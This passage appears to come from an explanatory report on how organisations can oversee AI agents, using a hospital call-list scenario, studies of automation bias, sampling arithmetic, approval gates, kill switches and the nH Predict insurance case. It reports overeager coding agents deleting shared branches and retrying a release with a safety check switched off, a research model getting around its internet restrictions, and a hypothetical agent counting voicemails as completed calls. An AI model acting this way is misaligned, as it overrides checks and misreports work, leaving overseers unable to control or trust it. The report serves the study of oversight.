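The rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4% for GPT-5.1 and 6.6% for one small open model. Factual errors were only part of the cause. In 19 cases, participants switched to a wrong answer after reading an analysis whose conclusion was correct. One participant had correctly judged that a patient's earwax was causing no trouble, since the patient heard well, but changed the answer after reading in the analysis that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". In 58.9% of the explanations that Cheng and colleagues coded, participants said they had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

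The study had no group that reconsidered without AI, so some participants may have switched answers because they looked at the question twice, rather than because of the wording. Participants also trusted the AI too little. They were right in 57.5% of cases, but would have been right in 65% if they had always copied the models.

Explanations can also help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis alone, or a ranked list of five with short justifications, brought no significant gain. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave that wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with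 about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that visible reasoning lets experts find the faulty step. But the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis). Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The manager can ask the agent to quote the sentence behind each mark, because a nurse can look for that sentence in the note but has nothing to look up if the agent only explains why it is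 confident.

### How often models guess

Checking would be easier if models declined to answer questions they could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they give a wrong answer instead, using a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

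In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% means that a model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16, so about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. With a rate of 4%, the second gives one or two wrong answers, or under 3% of the answers it gives. The second model is much safer for a user who sees only the answers.

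However, a low rate doesn't prove ability. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, and a model that declined every question would score zero. The test also concerns general facts, so to find out how often its own agent guesses, the hospital can include some notes that don't mention appointments and count how many the agent marks "unclear". The manager would first have to add "unclear" as a third label.

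An AI's guesses may also make the people who read them less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice has this effect even when it is wrong and people earn more for being accurate.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

One common remedy is to have the reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in two early experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the likelihood that each defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also gave an assessment, which was correct in the first two cases and contradicted the testimony in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the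 assessment and half afterwards.

In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. Those who judged first then saw the assessment too, and had to confirm or modify it as their final verdict. Only 43.2% of these final verdicts were correct. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right at first abandoned their answer.

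Across both groups, only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the AI's wrong assessment when they had to confirm or modify it. Another 67 settled on "medium", which was also wrong. A wrong output can therefore do harm by making people doubt what they had correctly seen, and a hospital that counted only agreement with the AI would not detect this harm.

The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. When the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its assessments made better initial judgements than people who saw the assessments first. But after the first group saw the assessments, 31.3% of them were right on all three cases the AI got wrong, hardly more than the 29.5% in the other group.

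Later studies have not strengthened the case for answering before seeing the AI's opinion. Everyone in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues answered first, and they still gave up some of their right answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, overall accuracy was about the same in either order. But clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which decide a patient's treatment.

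That trial also revealed an unexpected drawback of having the clinician answer first. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and Everett and colleagues found that these answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. If the clinician's answer has influenced the AI's, agreement between them provides little reassurance.

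Writing an answer down first is still useful because it leaves a record to compare with the AI's answer. For the record to work as a check, the AI must not have access to it, and the person who wrote it should not settle disagreements alone. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that the person judge first, the AI offer a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee resolve any conflict.

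### The verification bottleneck

AI can produce answers faster than people can check them, and answers to the hardest problems usually take longest to check. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, argue that the limiting step in solving problems with AI is shifting from finding a solution to verifying it. They surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Accuracy on four mathematical problems fell from 95.2% on the simplest to 47.8% on the most complex. Participants remained fairly confident that their solutions to the harder problems were right, but less confident that they could prove it.

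This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had no comparison group, participants joined and left between surveys, and people get harder problems wrong with or without AI. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* supports the argument with its finding that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. If so, reviewers do the least checking on the output that most needs it, and the hospital needs ways to check that take less effort than redoing the work.

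### Six ways to check

| Check | How it works | Cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answer first | A nurse marks the note before seeing the agent's mark | As much time as doing the work without AI | Errors she and the agent share |
| Tracing claims to sources | She finds the sentence that supports the mark | Less than a full reading, but it grows with the number of claims | Omissions; errors in the source |
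| Recomputation | An analyst repeats the calculation by another route | Low for a subtraction, high for a complex model | Wrong data; a wrong method used both times |
| Second model | Another company's model marks the notes without seeing the first marks | Little money, plus a person's time for each disagreement | Errors both models make |
| Formal proof | A program checks every logical step from stated assumptions to a conclusion | Skilled work to state the claim exactly | False assumptions; a claim that leaves out what matters |
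| Sampling | People check a random selection of outputs | Depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the number of outputs | Most rare errors, and individual errors outside the sample |

Tracing works well against invented claims but can miss omissions. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, describe a fluent AI summary of a patient's history that leaves out a recent change of medication. A physician could trace every sentence to the record and find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, she would have to start from the record and ask what the summary should contain.

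Recomputation is most useful for the trial's final result. If the agent reports that 20% of patients who didn't get a call came back, compared with 12% of those who did, an analyst can recount both groups in a spreadsheet within minutes. But if both use a file that lists some patients twice, she will get the same wrong answer.

A second model is cheap enough to run on all 5,000 notes, and there is some evidence that it helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage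 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. It may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers planted the errors. Other models may easily spot a planted error but share the mistakes that a model makes naturally. If two models each misread 10% of notes and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of notes. If the same ambiguous abbreviation misleads both, they could both be wrong on as many as 10%, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A second answer from the same model is even less independent. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased AI answers greatly reduced the benefit to less experienced physicians, and further reasoning by the AI did not correct this.

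Formal proof gives the strongest assurance, but only for claims that someone can state exactly. A programmer could prove that the hospital's scheduling software never assigns a nurse two calls at once. Either a person or an AI can write the proof, because a program checks each step and accepts only valid ones. But the software could meet this condition by scheduling no calls at all. Formal proof also can't establish that a patient understood her medicines.

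The hospital does not have the resources to run every check on every output. Pan and colleagues propose scaling the effort to how severe the harm from an error would be, how urgent or irreversible the resulting action is, how uncertain or disputed the output is, and whether bias against some group of patients is likely. Their proposal comes without trial data, but it gives sensible results here. A wrong "appointment" mark makes one comparison in the trial slightly less clear, so checking a sample is enough. If the agent were recommending a change of dose, someone should check every recommendation against the patient's record.

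### How many outputs to sample

Suppose a nurse checks 60 notes at random and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 60 correct notes is

(1 − p)^60

At an error rate of 5%, this is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A clean sample would therefore be unlikely if the rate were 5% or more, but quite possible if it were 3% or 4%. Setting the chance to exactly 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

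p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

In 5,000 notes, that could mean about 240 wrong marks. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of notes checked.

| Notes checked, with no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the nurse finds one error in the 60 notes, the limit rises to about 7.7%. Correcting that note and reporting a clean sample would be a mistake, because the error is evidence about the 4,940 notes she didn't read.

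The limit applies to the notes as a whole. If a tenth of the patients came from a ward that writes its notes differently, a sample of 60 would include about six notes from that ward. Six correct notes are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% there, so the manager should sample that ward separately if she has reason to worry about it.

The calculation also assumes that the nurse notices every error in the notes she checks. If she notices only half, the true error rate could be as high as about 10% even when she finds no errors in a sample of 60. If she notices a fifth, roughly the share of wrong answers that people rejected in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, it could be as high as 24%. Planting known errors among the notes would measure how many she catches. Hiding the agent's marks from her would avoid much of the problem. The nurse reads and marks each sampled note herself, a colleague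 compares her marks with the agent's, and a third person settles the differences. Checking all 5,000 notes this way would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but checking a sample is practical.

The manager should base the sample size on the error rate she can accept in the trial. If that is 2%, she needs 150 notes without an error, which would take the nurse five hours to check at two minutes each. If the supplier changes the model, she will need a new sample, because the 150 notes are evidence only about the old model.

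## Authorising the action and overseeing its execution

Suppose the nurse finds no errors in her 150 notes. The hospital runs the trial, and calls lower readmissions from 20% to 12% among patients who went home without a follow-up appointment. The manager checks the figures and accepts them, but she still has to decide whether to start the calls. They would take nurses away from other work, so she could believe the result and still leave the nurses where they are. If she does start the calls, the agent will have to manage the weekly list in circumstances she did not foresee.

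Accepting an analysis, committing to an action and carrying it out are separate acts, and a person can lose authority between any two of them. If the manager signs the trial report and the agent treats her signature as approval to start calling, the calls begin before anyone has considered whether they are worth the nurses' time. If she commits to calling 200 patients a week, the agent might replace those who don't answer with others who do, until the nurses are mostly phoning people who are easy to reach. An agent can also go straight from analysis to execution, for example by re-estimating every Sunday whom a call would help and changing Monday's list to match. The manager might accept each estimate if she saw it, but nobody has committed to calling the patients on any of these lists.

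### Writing the "because" section

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a company executive, points out that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. A manager in Cristofaro and colleagues' Italian study of smaller companies described a partial remedy. At the manager's company, AI compares and ranks the options, but a person must write the "because" section of the decision record, which states why the company chose the option and who answers for the reasons.

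The hospital manager might write that the nurses will phone patients who have no follow-up appointment because the trial found a clear benefit and a nurse can book the appointment during the call. Writing only that the agent ranked this option first would not be enough. She would add that 200 calls at nine minutes each take 30 hours a week, which she is taking from clinic reminders. The trial could not show whether that exchange was worthwhile, and she might not have noticed she was making it if she had only clicked "approve".

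She can get around the requirement by asking the agent to draft her reasons, or by paraphrasing its summary without thinking. The Italian study did not test whether the requirement changed any decisions. It probably helps to ask for something a summary rarely contains, such as what would have led her to decide otherwise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest asking people similar questions at high-stakes moments, for example what assumption their approval rests on.

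The record should also include dissent. A ranking puts the options in a single order even when the people who know the work disagree, and some of the Italian managers worried that this made disagreement harder to see. One said their company documents dissent as well as outcomes, and escalates decisions when uncertainty is high. A useful entry records who disagreed, why, and what would show that they were right. If a ward nurse expects the calls to fail patients who speak little English, the manager can write that down and check after four weeks how many of those patients the nurses reached. If readmissions do not fall, the manager already has one explanation to investigate.

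Some decisions should never pass to the agent, however well it performs. Cristofaro and colleagues include these non-delegable classes of decision among the limits on execution, along with logging and the ability to interrupt. The hospital's list might include changing a patient's medicines, contacting anyone other than the patient, changing who qualifies for a call and changing the agent's own permissions. If the list instead reserved "important decisions" for people, the agent would have to judge which decisions are important, and so would set its own limits. An entry such as "any message to a number that is not the patient's" is better, because the hospital's software can compare the number with the patient's record.

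### How one instruction becomes many decisions

Like nurses, an agent interprets a decision as it carries it out, but it does so faster and usually out of sight. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions. The agent therefore made almost a third of the planning decisions, which are the most likely to reopen the question. These figures are approximate because an AI model classified the decisions from transcripts, and hospital administration may differ from programming.

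The agent also took more actions between instructions in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions, about 16 compared with about eight in sessions where the user made most of the execution decisions. Users who left most of the planning to the agent therefore had more to check afterwards.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, adapted from the company's incident log, of agents that tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In a third case, a safety check blocked a software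 release, and the agent tried again with the check switched off. The agent decided what the request meant in the first two cases and overrode a check in the third.

The hospital's agent could do something similar without deleting anything. If a third of the patients don't pick up, it might start counting voicemails as completed calls. That would change the manager's test of success, though it would look like bookkeeping in the log. Her weekly report could show nearly every call as completed when a third of the patients had never spoken to a nurse.

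### Approving every step

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent asks permission before each action. Claude Code does this by default before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may have been sound, but Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

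Attention runs out when a person must approve every action. A manager who gives an agent 40 instructions a day, each leading to ten actions, would receive 400 requests. At 30 seconds each, they would take 3 hours 20 minutes, nearly half her working day, and she could still not have checked anything properly. A real check might mean opening a patient's record, reading the latest notes and asking a colleague, which could easily take 8 minutes. At that rate, 400 requests would take more than 53 hours. If she has one hour a day for checks, she can examine seven requests, less than 2% of the total.

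Many people respond by no longer approving each action. According to The Decoder's report on usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching for problems, although we can't tell from the data whether they interrupted at the right moments.

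### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that more time would not solve the problem. To oversee an agent, a person needs sustained attention, an accurate picture of what the agent is doing and enough skill to recognise a bad step. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can follow, so she starts approving requests without examining them. The agent also does work that she used to do, so she gets less practice and becomes worse at spotting errors. Lisanne Bainbridge called this pattern an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system can do, the less ready its operator is for the rare cases it can't handle.

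The last step in the argument is that training could make approval even less thoughtful. Developers may treat approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce agents that write more such summaries. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The claims about volume and attention are the best supported and fit the experiments on automation bias. The evidence that AI erodes skills is newer and relies partly on self-reports, although research on older forms of automation suggests a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

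Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, often while the plan is still unfolding. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users gives the objection some support, since it suggests that people do change how they supervise. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but they expect a decline in the attention and judgement people need to use them.

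Despite its title, the paper leaves room for human oversight. Its remedies include limits on what an agent may do without approval, a check before consequential steps, and batch review of related actions. These leave the person fewer decisions and place them where they matter.

An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose two of the 400 daily requests would do serious harm, and a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request catches 20% of the harmful ones. She misses 1.6 a day on average. Now suppose she examines only the ten requests that would be hard to undo, spends 8 minutes on each (80 minutes in total) and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them. If both harmful requests are among the ten, she misses an average of 0.2 a day, and if only one is, she misses 1.1. She misses fewer than before as long as more than 22% (0.2 ÷ 0.9) of the harmful requests are among those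 she examines.

This deals with the volume of decisions but doesn't preserve skill. A manager who makes ten decisions a day may be more alert, but she does even less of the underlying work. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do the task without AI. The hospital's nurses could choose 20 patients by hand each month, which would also give the manager an independent list to compare with the agent's.

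The person also needs to see the action itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If the agent is about to remove 30 patients from a list, the approval screen should show their names, not just a sentence about "tidying the list".

### Gates, limits and monitoring

An organisation can combine four kinds of control:

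| Control | What the person does | Where it works best | How she can lose authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Accepts or rejects every action | Short, unfamiliar tasks with few steps | She gets more requests than she can examine |
| Approval at set gates | Examines certain kinds of action before they happen | Serious actions that are hard to undo | A harmful step falls between the gates |
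| Limits fixed in advance | Writes down what the agent may do, and how often | Frequent actions that are easy to undo | The limits are vague, or many permitted steps add up to something she would have refused |
| Monitoring with a power to stop | Watches for warning signs and halts the agent | Long tasks in which harm builds up gradually | The warning or her decision comes too late |

Limits and monitoring suit reversible actions, because someone can repair a mistake afterwards. Serious irreversible actions need an approval gate, since even perfect monitoring may detect the first one only after it has happened. Trivial irreversible actions, such as sending a text message to confirm a call time, do not need a gate, because a manager who had to approve every such message would soon stop reading them.

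Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how quickly someone notices the mistake. A nurse can restore a patient's deleted name to the call list with one click. But if the patient becomes seriously ill over the weekend because nobody phoned her, restoring her name on Monday doesn't undo the harm.

Claude Code's "auto mode", which Anthropic built to reduce approval requests, combines limits with an automatic gate. The agent can freely read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project, where the user can review and undo the changes. A second AI model checks most other actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user has not authorised. This model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

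In Anthropic's tests, this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or one or two in a day of 400 actions. But it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change to a program does not authorise overwriting the program's shared history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode where the stakes are high. The test results suggest that the manager should name the actions she permits, because even a capable model can read too much into a general instruction.

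Organisations already use different arrangements for different tasks. *Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026) identifies three arrangements in a study of generative AI in eight organisations. In "AI Recommendation", the people who use an output verify it. In "AI-Supported Work", people do the core work and AI contributes at structured checkpoints. In "AI-Led Workflows", AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at gates and handle exceptions. Ozturk and Hartzel argue that uniform oversight fails because tasks differ, and they link six characteristics of a task to the arrangement that organisations consider workable. The arrangements that organisations consider workable may not produce the best decisions, but the hospital could reasonably use all three. The manager verifies the agent's trial analysis, a nurse conducts each call with the agent's summary to hand, and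 the agent runs the weekly schedule.

### What a power to stop requires

Monitoring protects people only if someone can act on a warning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that number still has permission. A person or a monitoring system stops the job by withdrawing the permission. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of permissions, which OpenAI uses to handle the large number of requests.

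Two features of this design would be useful in any workplace. The stop does not rely on the job's own code, so it works even if that code is faulty or doesn't respond to the instruction. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects every request, so jobs can't keep running without control.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction arrives. Somebody must first notice a problem and decide to stop, and a faster switch is little help if they don't know whether they are supposed to use it. In a September case described in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI's monitoring detected that a research model had found a way around its internet restrictions, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion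 about whether it should have stopped. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

The damage an agent can do before it stops depends on the whole delay:

actions before the stop = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

An agent that sends ten messages a minute will send about six in 35 seconds and 1,500 in two and a half hours. The hospital can shorten the middle part of the delay by writing down in advance who may stop the agent and which signs are enough to justify stopping it.

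A monitor can also pause the agent first and then leave the decision to a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since a series of acceptable steps can still have an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can then take her time deciding whether the work should continue. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were of low severity.

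Stopping an agent can also do harm. If the hospital's agent halts on Monday morning and nobody has another list, 200 patients may not get a call. The nurses therefore need a copy of the last approved list to work through without the agent.

### What the agent may change on the call list

The manager can now write down which changes the agent may make alone:

| Change | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
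| Reorder the calls within a morning | The agent | No patient loses a call |
| Retry a number that nobody answered | The agent, up to three times | The limit keeps it from pestering patients |
| Add a patient who meets the written criteria | The agent, while the list has free places | The manager has already settled the criteria |
| Remove a patient who is back in hospital | The agent, with a notice to the ward nurse | The record settles the matter, and the nurse can spot a mix-up |
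| Remove a patient because a call seems unlikely to help | The ward nurse, beforehand | The patient could fall ill before anyone notices a mistake |
| Contact a relative instead of the patient | The ward nurse, beforehand | Nobody can take back private information |
| Count a voicemail as a completed call | The manager | It changes the test of success |
| Change who qualifies for a call | The manager | It reopens the question |

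The third row needs care once the list has 200 names, because the agent can then add a patient only by dropping another. The hospital should treat that change as a removal and send it to the nurse. If she receives seven proposed removals a week and spends 8 minutes on each, reviewing them takes her 56 minutes. If she receives 70, it takes more than nine hours, and the manager should find out why the agent is proposing so many removals before asking anyone to approve them faster.

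The hospital's scheduling system, not the agent, should enforce these rules by checking each change before it takes effect. The nurse on duty can withdraw the agent's access without asking anyone, for instance if a patient complains that the hospital phoned her daughter or if removals suddenly double. The nurses then work from the last approved list, and only the manager can restore the agent's access.

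## What makes a decision-maker's authority real

The hospital's rules let the ward nurse refuse a removal and let the nurse on duty stop the agent. But if the ward nurse knows only what the agent has written about a patient, she will probably approve the removal, and in effect the agent will have decided. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses how this happens between people, such as a chief executive and a division manager.

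### When only the adviser is informed

In their model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an adviser, a person the paper calls the agent, investigates them for her. The projects look alike until somebody investigates. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the adviser has probability e. They may prefer different projects, because the adviser might favour one that advances his career or spares him work.

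If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite whatever he recommends. If only the adviser is informed, she approves his proposal unexamined. This is a sensible choice, because at least one project would do her serious harm, and a blind guess is riskier than a proposal that will probably bring her some benefit. The adviser therefore effectively decides with probability

(1 − E) × e

If E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, this is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. He decides 72% of the time, although she has the right to overrule him every time.

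| Who is informed | Probability | Who effectively decides |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | The principal |
| Only the principal | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | The principal |
| Only the adviser | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | The adviser |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | Nobody, and no project goes ahead |

The principal's formal right matters only when both the principal and the adviser are informed, which happens in 18% of cases. If the adviser held the right instead, he would get his way in those cases too, and nothing else would change.

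How much she loses depends on how closely their goals match. Let α be the average value to her of the adviser's favourite project, as a share of the value of her own favourite. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect to get this share of the best possible result:

E + (1 − E) × e × α

With α = 0.9, she gets 85%. In the earlier hospital example, the list that answered the wrong question avoided 4 readmissions and the better list avoided 16, which corresponds to an α of 0.25. With that α, she would get only 38%.

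The model is about people with their own interests, so only part of it applies to an AI adviser. An AI system has no career to advance, but its recommendations can still miss the principal's goal because someone gave it the wrong target or because its supplier profits from a different one. The link between information and control also applies, but the part about motivation does not. In the model, the principal may gain by knowing less, because an adviser puts in less effort if she is likely to overrule him. Checking an AI system's output does not make its work worse, so the hospital manager does not gain in this way from knowing less.

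An AI adviser is worse in one respect, because it may guess when it is uninformed, whereas the adviser in the model prefers to admit his ignorance and recommend nothing. If the AI always recommends something, it decides all of the 80% of cases in which the principal is uninformed. It is guessing in a tenth of those cases, and she can't tell which ones.

### The nH Predict case

A dispute over an American insurer shows how hard it can be to establish who has real authority. Medicare Advantage is a programme in which private insurers provide the US government's health cover, mainly for older people. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought a company called naviHealth in 2020 and uses it to manage care after a hospital stay. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients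 to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the software for the health news site STAT in 2023, in articles reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. One case involved another naviHealth client, Security Health Plan. The algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

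People handled the estimate at every stage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, all nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot determine that the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review the patient's clinical information and decide.

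Internal documents obtained by STAT show that naviHealth required the coordinators to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's projected days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. One coordinator had 27 patients. If the algorithm had projected 17 days for each, or 459 days in total, the 1% target would have allowed between four and five extra days across the whole group, and the 3% target about 14. An association of nursing homes described a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the projected date. That patient alone would have exceeded either allowance, unless others left early.

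UnitedHealth told STAT that it does not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It says medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's coverage criteria. NaviHealth added that the target was one of several measures and that the company did not apply it to any individual patient's care.

Even if the company is right that only physicians deny care, the algorithm could still have a great deal of control. The only decision coordinators could make alone was to grant extra days, and a target for length of stay put pressure on that decision. Whether the physicians corrected for this depends on how well they knew each case. In 2021, when coordinators complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT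 that the company was unaware of the complaint and trains physicians to read all the documents.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and no court has yet decided whether the nH Predict algorithm made the decisions. A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but let two contract claims proceed. Under UnitedHealth's insurance documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make claim decisions, and the court must decide whether the company did so. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), gave the plaintiffs access to documents on whether the designers meant nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and on the pay and performance reviews of the staff who make recommendations. UnitedHealth must also identify the members of its AI Review Board, but it does not have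 to disclose the source code.

In September, UnitedHealth Group again denied liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). In May, the magistrate judge had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may have changed, because the judge later asked both sides to propose new deadlines (Elkins, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

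Two figures often cited in the dispute prove less than they seem to. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces the algorithm's supposed "90% error rate" to the complaint, where it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so the 90% figure does not show how often the other denials were wrong. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after 2019. But the insurer began using naviHealth's staff and its algorithm at the same time, so the figure does not show whether the staff or the algorithm caused the increase.

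### Independent information and time

In the model, a reviewer gains real authority when E rises, and E includes only what she can find out for herself. Two days before Frances Walter's insurer refused to pay, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Walter had recovered enough, but the estimate was not evidence of its own accuracy. The useful evidence was in the nursing home's notes, and a reviewer could have learned more by phoning the staff.

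She also needs to know what the recommendation leaves out. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of a stay depends on family support and what patients can afford, as well as their health. Some earlier patients left because their money ran out, so the algorithm may have learned to predict early discharge for people who were still ill. A reviewer who knows this can ask whether it applies to the patient whose case she is reviewing.

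She should not count on the adviser to volunteer such facts. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose goals differ enough from his superior's benefits from withholding information that would help her investigate. An AI system's supplier might have this motive even if the system does not. Hospital staff told STAT that when they asked insurers to explain denials, the insurers often answered, "That's proprietary."

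The coordinators seem to have had little time to gather information. The one with 27 patients saw her list grow to 40 in a week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves an hour per patient for collecting records, attending meetings, speaking to the family and deciding whether to argue for a longer stay. HEALTH CARE un-covered also mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that software at the insurer Cigna let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second. A doctor working at that speed still has the formal right to decide, but E is practically zero.

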